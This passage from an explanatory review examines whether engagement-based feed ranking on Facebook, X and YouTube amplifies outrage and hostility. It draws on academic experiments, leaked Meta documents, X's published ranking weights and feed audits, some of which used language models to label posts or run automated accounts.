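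The share counts also come from platforms that rank posts. If Facebook was already showing posts about opponents to more people, those posts would collect more shares even if each reader was no more willing to share them. Rathje and colleagues could not separate the two effects. In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, Moehring (2023) compared posts on Reddit's main forum for American politics that had almost equal ranking scores, so a tiny difference decided which came first. Moving from second place to first raised the number of new comments by 43.6%. Moehring also estimated that ranking the forum purely to maximise comments would slightly raise the average user's share of negative comments, with the largest increases among people who preferred less credible publishers.

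Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, measured hostility more directly. They had a language model label 62,118 Facebook posts by partisan American accounts in July 2024, and checked its labels against those of two people. In an ordinary week, hostile posts drew 43% more reactions than other posts on conservative accounts and 46% more on liberal ones. After a gunman shot Donald Trump on 13 July, posts expressing solidarity overtook hostile ones on conservative accounts, drawing 53% more reactions than other posts, while hostile posts still drew 20% more. After Joe Biden gave up his campaign on 21 July, the same happened on liberal accounts, where solidarity posts drew 91% more reactions and hostile posts 79% more.

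These findings are correlations, and a later field experiment found that posts expressing partisan animosity drew no more engagement than other political posts. Some of the extra engagement that hostile posts appear to get may therefore be due to their political content.

### Moral words and the letters X, Y and Z

Other researchers count moral-emotional words, which express both a moral judgement and a feeling. The category is wider than anger and includes "kill", "protest" and "compassion". In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) found that each such word was associated with about 20% more retweets in debates about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They called this moral contagion.

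In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) tried the method on six other collections of tweets. The effect appeared in two of them before they adjusted for things like the number of followers. They had enough information to repeat the original adjustments in those same two collections, and afterwards the effect remained in tweets about the Mueller report but disappeared in tweets about COVID-19.

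They then tested a deliberately absurd theory, "XYZ contagion", by counting how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. Tweets with more of these letters tended to get more retweets in four of the six collections. Taken alone, the letter count also predicted retweets better than the count of moral-emotional words in five of the six. The letters themselves don't make people share tweets, but the count may reflect a tweet's length or some other difference between tweets. An association found in millions of tweets can therefore be statistically solid without explaining why people share them.

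In reply, *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered replication of the original study with 849,266 messages. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more shares. Across 27 pooled studies from five laboratories, the increase was 12%, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%. The association is therefore real, but smaller than first estimated.

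More data can't fully resolve Burton and colleagues' objection, because a meaningless correlation can also replicate. Experiments are more persuasive because the researchers choose the wording themselves. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) found in experiments that moral-emotional wording made people more willing to share a message, although people who say in a survey that they would share something may not actually do so. Partisans who shared such messages seemed more committed to their own side, but the other side saw them as less open-minded and less worth talking to.

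On Upworthy, by contrast, headlines with more moral words got fewer clicks. Even with the same users, a system trained on shares could therefore learn to promote moralising posts, and one trained on clicks could learn to avoid them.

### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

In a longer experiment, reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. The extension only recorded their activity for the first two weeks, then began hiding toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half of them.

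The extension hid any text with a toxicity score above 0.3. A score of 0.3 means that roughly three in ten human raters would call the text toxic. Raters counted a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and might make someone leave a discussion. The researchers didn't tell participants what the extension would hide. It hid 7% of the items on their screens, and the average toxicity of what remained was 73% lower than in the control group.

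When the extension hid toxic content, people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 9%. They saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. An index of all the engagement measures fell by 0.054 of a standard deviation, which is small. Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. A platform that reduces toxicity may therefore lose some business to one that doesn't.

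The toxicity of what participants wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension did not alter their own posts. This is strong evidence that seeing toxic posts leads people to write more of them, even without a change in the ranking.

It's less certain that toxicity itself had kept people on Facebook. Removing 7% of any feed might make it duller, and this experiment had no group that lost harmless posts instead. The researchers therefore ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people, some of whom saw more toxic posts than others. Those who saw more were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, a relative increase of 18%, even though doing so took time and earned them nothing. The researchers attributed this to curiosity.

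One result counts against a fast feedback loop. The extension hid posts after the page had loaded, so the platforms could not detect it. For six weeks, people in the treatment group could not like or answer most toxic posts in their desktop browsers. If the platforms had adjusted quickly to each person's reactions, they should have started sending that group fewer toxic posts. But the posts they sent to the two groups, including those the extension hid, were equally toxic on average. The platforms may still have learned from other users, or from the participants' phones, where the extension didn't work and participants did roughly 40% of their browsing.

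### Fear and anxiety

The evidence that people respond more to fearful content is weaker and less consistent than the evidence for hostile content. Fearful words lowered clicks on Upworthy, while earlier studies that Robertson and colleagues cite link fear to sharing. None of the experiments above separately measured the reactions that fear seems most likely to cause, such as rereading and private sharing.

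*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that measured anxiety itself, using a similar extension with 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. Hiding toxic posts for six weeks raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 of a standard deviation, and the proportion of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. This time, the extension also hid a similar number of randomly chosen non-toxic posts for one comparison group, whose mental health didn't change.

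The researchers attribute the harm to loneliness, which rose by 0.34 of a standard deviation. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from big accounts. Most of the hidden political posts with a recognisable affiliation came from the user's own side. A friend's furious post about the other party may make the reader feel less alone.

We can't tell from the experiment whether anxious people engage more, or whether frightening posts make people anxious. Its software screened for rudeness, so a calm, polite warning about burglars would have passed the filter. The results do make it risky to assume that a toxic feed is frightening, or that people would be happier if someone quietly removed the toxic posts.

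### How people learn to post outrage

Ordinary users, like professional creators, adjust what they post in response to likes and shares. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million of their tweets. Users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. Two experiments with 240 people in total supported the explanation that users learn from this feedback. This learning resembles the training of a ranking model, in that rewarded behaviour becomes more common.

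People also copied the tone of those around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, users' behaviour depended less on the likes they received. Hiding like counts might therefore reduce outrage least in these networks.

Most social media users never post seriously harmful content. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (2025) found that small groups of very active users, between 3% and 7% of the total, produced most of the severely toxic comments on Reddit and most of the false news on Facebook. Americans guessed that 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments. A hostile feed is therefore poor evidence of how hostile its users are. A few prolific users can supply the posts, and readers' reactions can then determine how widely those posts spread.

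### What people react to and what they want

Even a large, reliable *r* would not show that users want hostile posts. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 engaged with and what they said they wanted. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave clearly more coins to reliable sources but engaged just as much with unreliable ones.

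The researchers counted a gap whenever somebody engaged with a low-quality kind of post and then gave that kind one coin or none. By that rule, 34 of the 38 people who otherwise qualified had a gap. The rule is generous, because ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so a person with no strong dislikes could easily give a post one coin and also tap on it. The researchers interviewed only people with a gap and analysed 20 of those interviews, so we can't tell from the interviews how common the problem is.

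They are more useful for showing what people would choose with time to think. Each participant arranged posts into an ideal feed for an invented person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by the engagement they had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than random orderings did. Participants also put reliable sources near the top and kept a similar mix of political views. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then being shown a great many more.

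Choosing for an invented person may encourage respectable answers, and the study measured the quality of sources rather than hatred or fear. The survey by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues is more relevant. It asked participants how much money they would need to read more posts like the ones they had just seen. People seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. Swearing made no difference to the amount they wanted, and people found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version. Yet toxic posts made people more likely to open the comments, and a system that learns only from those clicks has no information about which posts they would have paid to avoid.

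## Company records: what platforms found in their own ranking systems

Some Facebook employees foresaw this problem in 2017, when the company began to reward posts that drew strong reactions without checking whether people were glad to have reacted that way. Much of what outsiders know about that decision comes from internal documents leaked in 2021. Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave many of them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and newspapers reported on them at length.

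### Five points for an angry face

In 2016 Facebook added love, haha, wow, sad and angry buttons to the like. A year later its engineers gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like in the formula that ranks the News Feed (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Washington Post). According to Nieman Lab (2021), people were talking to each other less on Facebook, and the engineers took an emoji reaction as a sign that a post had made a deeper impression, because choosing one takes an extra step.

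The formula gave an angry face the same weight as a heart. One employee asked whether this would give the feed a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". The employee thought it might also let in spam, abuse and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg has acknowledged that people can use reactions to show dislike.

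### The 2018 points

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would try to get people to interact more with friends and family and spend less time passively watching, especially video. He cited research on well-being and said he expected time on the site to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, found a second motive in memos and training videos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared users might eventually leave.

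The company called the new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and measured it in points. A like earned 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook ranked posts in the feed to produce as much of this interaction as possible.

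Here is how those points treat two posts, with invented probabilities and no multipliers. Suppose the model predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking a calm post, a 0.5% chance of giving it an approving reaction and a 0.2% chance of writing a significant comment:

0.10 × 1 + 0.005 × 5 + 0.002 × 30 = 0.185

For a hostile post, it predicts a 2% chance of a like, a 2% chance of an angry reaction and a 1.5% chance of a comment:

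0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 + 0.015 × 30 = 0.57

The hostile post scores three times as high as the calm one, although the user is only about half as likely to respond to it in some way. Comments account for 0.45 of the hostile post's 0.57 points.

The change worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, time on the platform fell as expected, the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to one memo, users found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse, which the points system could not measure because it was built from clicks and comments.

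### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. A BuzzFeed list of 21 things that nearly all white people were supposedly guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who attacked BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

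BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, so Peretti had a reason to attack the new formula. Facebook's data scientists still took his complaint seriously and cited it in a memo that described "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They blamed the heavy weight that the formula gave to reshares, which they had found contained a great deal of misinformation, toxicity and violent content.

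In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that the social media team of an unnamed Polish party had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. The team said it did this because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement and that they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed their policies to suit the platform.

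This is testimony about the second loop, which runs through the people who write posts. The 80% is the Polish team's own estimate, and a party that has turned nasty has a reason to blame Facebook. Poland was also weeks away from European elections, and most parties use harsher language before elections. Still, the team described the mechanism without being able to see the formula, and its account is consistent with the formula's points. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months. That is much weaker evidence, because the count starts with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which gave Spaniards reason to argue angrily on any platform. The surveys from Italy and the United States that Germano and colleagues analysed point the same way, with similar doubts about the cause.

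### The fixes Facebook rejected

A data scientist proposed in April 2019 that Facebook limit "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach people who neither follow nor are friends with the original author. Colleagues later focused on downstream MSI, a part of the formula that raised a post in a user's feed if the model predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rank high in someone's feed partly because strangers were likely to argue over it after that person reshared it.

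In early tests, weakening this term for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. She reported afterwards that he was open to a test but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

That condition was hard to meet. In the invented example, Facebook loses 0.385 expected points each time it replaces the hostile post with the calm one, even if the user much prefers the calm one. As long as the company counted angry comments as meaningful interactions, almost any change that gave people less to be angry about would look like a loss in its tests.

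Another remedy failed because half of a high score can still be higher than the competing scores. Facebook could cut a post's score in half when software classified it as bad. But according to Nieman Lab, some posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top of a feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. The same thing can happen with small scores, since halving the hostile post's 0.57 gives 0.285, which would still beat the calm one.

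### Anger at zero

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. In 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. The data scientists found that users then got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before.

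The table applies the cut to the two invented posts and adds a third, a shocking video that makes people angry but gives them little to discuss:

| Post (invented probabilities) | Like | Reaction | Significant comment | Score with angry at 5 | Score with angry at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 10% | 0.5%, approving | 0.2% | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Hostile post | 2% | 2%, angry | 1.5% | 0.57 | 0.47 |
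| Shocking video | 2% | 2%, angry | 0.3% | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The video drops below the calm post, but the hostile post stays far above it because most of its score comes from comments. Facebook would have had to cut a significant comment from 30 points to 8 to put the hostile post below the calm one. So the reported fall in graphic violence is easy to believe, but it doesn't follow that political quarrels became much less prominent.

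Activity didn't fall when Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking, whereas hiding toxic posts in the 2022 browser experiment cut the time people spent on Facebook by 9%. The browser extension was a much bigger change, though, because it removed 7% of everything on the screen. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that angry was the least used reaction and that people chose love 25 to 30 times as often. It concluded that love had far more influence on which posts Facebook promoted. That is true of the feed as a whole, and it may be why activity didn't fall. But it doesn't show what happened to posts that drew mostly anger, since love reactions to a baby photo don't hold down an angry post about immigration.

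When Facebook cut the weight of one kind of reaction to zero, what people saw changed. This is the closest thing to a test of the feedback loop in the Facebook documents. However, Nieman Lab's summary doesn't include the size of the effects or whether the problem had been growing or had levelled off before 2020.

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. But Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, acknowledged that for sensitive subjects like politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. In August 2021, Facebook began to expand tests that gave less weight to whether someone was likely to comment on or share political posts. The company, now called Meta, partly reversed course in January 2025, when it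 announced that it would show people more political content again and rank it partly by what they had liked and viewed.

The leaked memos are good evidence that particular tests and warnings existed, but they don't reliably show how typical these were. The memos' writers could see the formula and the data, and they were writing for colleagues who could check their claims. However, most of the critical memos came from teams whose job was to find harm and who were competing for staff and influence. Haugen then chose what to copy, and reporters chose what to quote, so a study that found nothing wrong was unlikely to reach the public.

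### What Meta's researchers wrote about outrage

The BBC documentary *Inside the Rage Machine* made more documents public in March 2026. More than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders spoke to reporters for it, and Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, supplied dozens of internal research documents. One describes how sensitive content, such as posts that touch on people's moral beliefs, holds users' attention, especially when it outrages them, and adds that "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it".

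That sentence, written inside the company, describes the mistake at the centre of the loop. It supports the first two of the four links, that people react more to enraging content and that the system learns from the reaction. But the BBC's report gives neither the study's date nor its data, so we can't tell from it how large the effect was or whether Meta's current systems still make the same assumption. Another internal study noted that the algorithm tended to reward negativity and that some publishers would put profit before their audience's well-being. Facebook could "keep feeding users fast-food", the study said, "but that only works for so long".

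The documents also include figures for Reels, the short videos that Instagram launched in 2020 to compete with TikTok. Compared with posts in the main Instagram feed, Reels had 75% more bullying and harassment in the comments, 19% more hate speech and 7% more violence and incitement. Motyl attributes this to Reels launching without enough safeguards. The figures may therefore reflect moderation more than ranking, and the two products may attract different commenters. Motyl's account of the internal politics is more relevant. He said safety staff needed the Reels team's agreement to launch a protective feature, and the team had a reason to refuse "because toxic stuff gets more engagement than non-toxic".

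A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, said his team had worked on reducing "borderline" content, which is harmful but legal and includes misogyny and conspiracy theories. By his account, when Meta began losing ground to TikTok, managers told the team to let more of it through. "They sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down," he said. If Tim is right, managers deliberately loosened a restraint, which is different from software learning to promote anger. The two would still work together, because a ranking system can promote only what moderators leave up.

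Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, said the engineers needed to know little about the videos. To them, he said, each one was "just an ID, a different number". They relied on a separate safety team to deal with harmful posts. As TikTok adjusted its algorithm almost every week, Ding began to notice more borderline posts that appeared only after a user had been browsing for a while. A feedback loop would produce that pattern, but so would running out of popular videos and showing obscure ones that fewer moderators had checked.

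The BBC also interviewed Calum, 19, who said an algorithm had radicalised him from the age of 14. He said the videos made him angry and also "reflected the way I felt internally". He seems to have been angry before he saw them, so we can't tell from his account how much of his anger the feed caused and how much it learned from him.

Meta replied: "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong." TikTok called the claims fabricated and said that it invests in technology to stop harmful content from being viewed. Meta's reply addresses Tim's allegation, which concerns a decision by management, but not the internal study, because a system that treats outrage as a sign of enjoyment will amplify outrage whether or not anyone intends it. Facebook had bought Brandon Silverman's monitoring tool, CrowdTangle, and he remembers executives protesting that they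 weren't responsible for all of society's polarisation. "We're just saying you contribute to it," he told the BBC.

### X publishes its formula

X, by contrast, released its records itself. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's CSMaP, reports that when Twitter first published part of its code in March 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted half as much as a retweet. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found those weights in an accompanying file and remarked on how closely they resembled MSI, the formula Facebook's staff had begun to complain about five years earlier.

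PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X released the code of a new ranking system on 20 January 2026 and that its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks. The new ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by its sister company xAI. xAI's *X algorithm* states in its introduction that the developers "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". Engineers used to specify many of the facts about a post or a user that the software should consider. Now the model learns from users' past behaviour what predicts a like, a reply or a block.

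People still choose the weights, which X added in August. All the Facebook points from 2018 that Hagey and Horwitz list are positive, whereas X's formula subtracts heavily for some actions: 234 for a report, about 59 for muting the author and 31 for a block, according to Social Media Today. In the example of the woman and the politician's press release, the post earned 0.155 from a likely reply and an occasional like. A predicted chance of about 1 in 1,500 that she would report it would cancel that out. According to JOPR, when the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, X compresses the score into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a better balance.

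Social Media Today concludes that divisive posts still work on X but are risky. The risk is smaller than it looks, because the penalties hardly affect what X shows to people who enjoy arguing and never report or mute anyone.

Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, as saying that outsiders can run the ranker themselves. Several readers replied that nobody outside X can confirm that the public code is what the site uses. Both claims may be true. The code is good evidence of what the system is designed to do, but it contains no record of what the system has shown to anyone.

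### What Nikita Bier conceded and what he claimed

On 13 July 2026, Nikita Bier, then head of product at X, announced "a small tweak" that would show people's posts more often to their mutuals, the accounts that follow them and that they follow back. He said this data had been missing from the algorithm and that replies felt like a "battleground with people you don't recognize" as a result. His post, quoted in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), doesn't mention ragebait. Bier left the job in early August but stayed on as an adviser, according to *Head of Product at X steps down* (Hutchinson, 2026).

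404 Media quoted Bier's 18 August reply to the Stanford study, in which he credited the "15x boost" for friends' posts with cutting ragebait tenfold. He wrote that the largest cause of ragebait had been the model that predicts replies.

Bier's admission that X had known angry replies brought people more of what angered them deserves more trust than his claim that ragebait fell tenfold. He had seen the system from the inside and gained little by conceding the point. His admission is the plainest confirmation any platform's former executive has given that the loop existed. The claimed fall makes both Bier and a company he still advises look good, and he didn't say how X defines ragebait, how it counted it or over what period.

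The public code does show how the larger reply weight for people who follow each other, 20 instead of 5, could help. In the earlier example, the friend's holiday post scored 0.075 and ranked below the politician's press release, which scored 0.116. If the woman and her friend follow each other, the holiday post now scores 0.05 + 0.005 × 20 = 0.15 and ranks above the press release. The press release keeps its score, so the change works only for users whose friends post often enough to fill the top of the feed. The boost is also largest for friends the woman is likely to reply to, including an uncle she argues with about politics.

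There is little outside evidence on the reported tenfold fall in ragebait. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, had the first 300 posts in his feed counted after the July change. Accounts he follows supplied 37% of them, up from 27% in April, so strangers' share fell from 73% to 63%, a relative fall of about 14%. Ragebait could have fallen tenfold only if nearly all of it was among the posts that disappeared or were replaced by milder ones from other strangers. That is possible, but this is one careful user's feed, and X may have changed other things between April and July. Some users quoted by Zvi were delighted that their feeds were suddenly full of friends. In Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, the reporter repeated Bier's claim and added, "My feed suggests otherwise".

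### Changes at X since August

In October Musk announced two more changes to the recommendations. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described them as a move away from relying primarily on signals such as likes, reposts and replies. Those signals were still in the code in early December, when Mick went through that week's release with the help of an AI model. The penalty for a predicted press of "not interested" had grown since August, but the weight of a like had grown faster, so the penalty was now equal to 79 likes, down from 86.

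For ragebait, the comparison with replies matters more. Mick still gives 20 points for a reply between mutuals, which suggests that an ordinary reply is still worth 5. If so, the press release's score, with a 0.2% chance that the woman presses "not interested", has fallen from 0.051 in August to about 0.034. That is a real improvement, but it helps only people who use the button or resemble people who do.

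Two other rules in the December code deal with hostility more directly. Once X labels a post as an insult aimed at people, it stops showing the post in the "For You" feeds of anyone who doesn't follow the author. This rule applies however viewers would respond, so an eager audience for insults can't cancel it out. The second rule, which X has written but not switched on, would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it gets more than 7 reposts for every 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this measure "negativity", presumably because people pass on things that alarm or anger them without wanting to say they like them. The rule might catch some of the fearful sharing that the reply weights miss, but it might also catch useful posts such as flood warnings and appeals for missing children.

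## Audits of live feeds

Because X's public code doesn't record what anyone saw, outside researchers collect that information themselves through audits. They save the posts that a system shows to real or automated accounts and compare them with a baseline, usually a reverse-chronological feed. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, use this measure:

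amplification = (share in the ranked feed ÷ share in the baseline feed − 1) × 100%

If 6% of the posts in a chronological feed are toxic and 9% of those in the ranked feed are, the amplification is 50%.

The 50% figure can mislead in two ways. X's ranked "For You" feed includes posts by strangers and the chronological "Following" feed doesn't, so the figure combines the effect of ranking with the effect of a wider choice of posts. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed used as the baseline, because people follow accounts they found through the ranked feed and users write the kind of posts it promotes. The baseline may therefore already be angrier than it would be without the algorithm.

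Auditors also can't observe how the system is trained. If a woman's feed is angrier than the baseline, the system may have learned from her replies or from those of thousands of people like her, or it may simply favour popular posts, some of which are angry.

### Twitter's ranked feed in 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*. A browser extension saved the first ten posts of each person's ranked feed and hid them behind an overlay. At the same time, the researchers asked Twitter for the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, judging which emotions the author was expressing and reporting which ones they felt themselves.

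The table shows how much higher the ratings were for the ranked feed, in standard deviations of the ratings for the chronological one:

| Emotion | Expressed by the author | Felt by the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Anxiety | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Sadness | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Anger, political posts only | 0.75 | 0.37 |

Out-group hostility was 0.24 higher in the ranked feed. Its posts also left readers feeling worse about the other political side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). The effect was larger when the researchers compared only political posts, so a larger share of political content can't fully explain the ranked feed's anger. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, labelled the posts, so they don't depend on readers seeing anger in everything their opponents write.

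This audit is much better evidence about anger than about fear. The ranking amplified anxiety, the closest of these measures to fear, about half as much as it amplified anger. Readers' anxiety rose no more than their happiness, which also went up by 0.12.

The researchers had predicted that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry, since platforms test whether their algorithms keep users coming back. But readers reported more of all four emotions, including anger.

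### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see posts like the ones they were shown when they used Twitter. Overall, participants rated posts from the ranked feed slightly higher than those from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the ranked feed's political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so a company that measured only time spent would have missed users' lower ratings of its political posts.

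The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty posts 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring posts. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed was happier and less angry, anxious and partisan, and it contained less out-group hostility.

Almost all of the fall in hostility, however, came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, so people who say they dislike hostility may mean hostility towards their own side. The feed became less partisan mainly because it showed fewer posts from the reader's opponents, and it didn't significantly change how readers felt about either side.

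This drawback may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without out-group hostility, instead of at random, the feed contained far less hostility and no longer showed people more posts from their own side. The researchers had only twenty posts per person to choose from, about half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts by opponents.

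*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested letting people choose the values their feeds should favour. The order of posts in these feeds did not correlate with the order in the engagement-based feeds. Such a feed could become an echo chamber. Ziv Epstein, who studies values in feeds, told 404 Media that a feed containing only content aligned with the user's values would be "a very scary and dark reality".

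### Values and replies on X

Epstein and colleagues came closest to testing the feedback loop, because they compared what X amplified with what people replied to. Their baseline was stricter than the 2023 audit's. They took posts from the accounts that each of their 715 participants followed and measured which were more likely to appear in the "For You" feed. This avoids comparing posts from different pools, but it leaves out posts from strangers, who may supply much of the ragebait.

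A language model scored every post for 19 values, such as caring, tradition and personal success. For each person, the researchers then compared two orders of the values, one by how important the person said they were and one by how strongly X amplified them. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, −1 that one reverses the other, and 0 that they are unrelated. They made the same comparison for the posts people liked, reposted and replied to:

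| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values X amplified, in a second study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

Posts from followed accounts had a correlation of +0.30 with users' values, with no difference between the parties. So people had chosen accounts that broadly suited them, but X's selection from those accounts suited Democrats less well. For Republicans, both amplification figures are close to zero and have opposite signs, so the claim that X amplifies what users reject is well supported only for Democrats. When the researchers asked participants which values X was amplifying, they underestimated the mismatch.

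X gave the largest boost to posts that expressed tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society. It demoted posts about caring for others. Posts about security might include frightening ones about crime, but the researchers measured values, not fear or anger.

The evidence on replies is limited. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. About 65 of these (6.8%) were replies, split between two parties.

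The researchers saved the feeds first and recorded replies over the next 24 hours, so those replies can't have shaped the feeds. At best, they reveal a habit that may have shaped the feeds before they were saved. The same people's likes and reposts did match their values, so the number of disliked posts X shows them can't fully explain why they reply to such posts.

Another possible explanation is that X favours posts that are popular across the platform. Most of the posts that attracted engagement on X expressed values more typical of Republicans, so this would suit Democrats worse even if they never replied to anyone. Epstein told 404 Media that there might be more right-wing content on X, or that Democrats might be more willing to engage with posts they disagree with, and declined to speculate further.

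Epstein and colleagues write of "runaway feedback loops", but they compared different people's feeds at one time and didn't track any feed over time. Their data would look the same whether the mismatch had levelled off years ago or was growing every week. They acknowledge that the mechanism still needs a causal test with more data. Nikita Bier's later admission about angry replies makes the mechanism more believable, but it doesn't show how anyone's feed changed.

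### Accounts that never reply

Morosini and colleagues used 1,120 automated accounts on X instead of people, and ran them for 24 days from election day in November 2024. GPT-4o operated each account as one of 14 invented characters, which were based on census data and a survey of political types. Before the experiment, GPT-4o chose which accounts to follow. It then browsed the "For You" and "Following" feeds, each four times a day for about ten minutes at a time.

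The "For You" feed amplified toxic, political and right-leaning posts. It also amplified polarizing posts, which the researchers defined as posts that set groups against each other in a moral conflict. It didn't significantly amplify left-leaning posts, and it showed right-leaning accounts fewer of them than the "Following" feed did.

The accounts could like a post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it, but they couldn't write a reply. X still amplified toxic posts for them. It could have learned to do this from other people's replies or from the accounts' own likes, or it may have shown them posts from strangers who were ruder than the people they followed. A toxic feed therefore doesn't prove that its owner trained it by arguing. The main comparison averages the 24 days together, so it can't show whether the toxicity was growing.

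These three audits cover X between early 2023 and late 2024. X has since replaced its ranking model and given more weight to replies between friends, so the audits can't show how much angrier the posts in its current feed are than the baseline.

### YouTube after 2019

Early fears about recommendations centred on YouTube, where critics described "rabbit holes" that led viewers from ordinary videos to extremist ones. A 2022 *Systematic review* counted seven studies of YouTube's recommendations and extremist content, six of which implicated the system. But YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce the spread of borderline videos, and most later research suggests that they do not lead viewers to extremist content.

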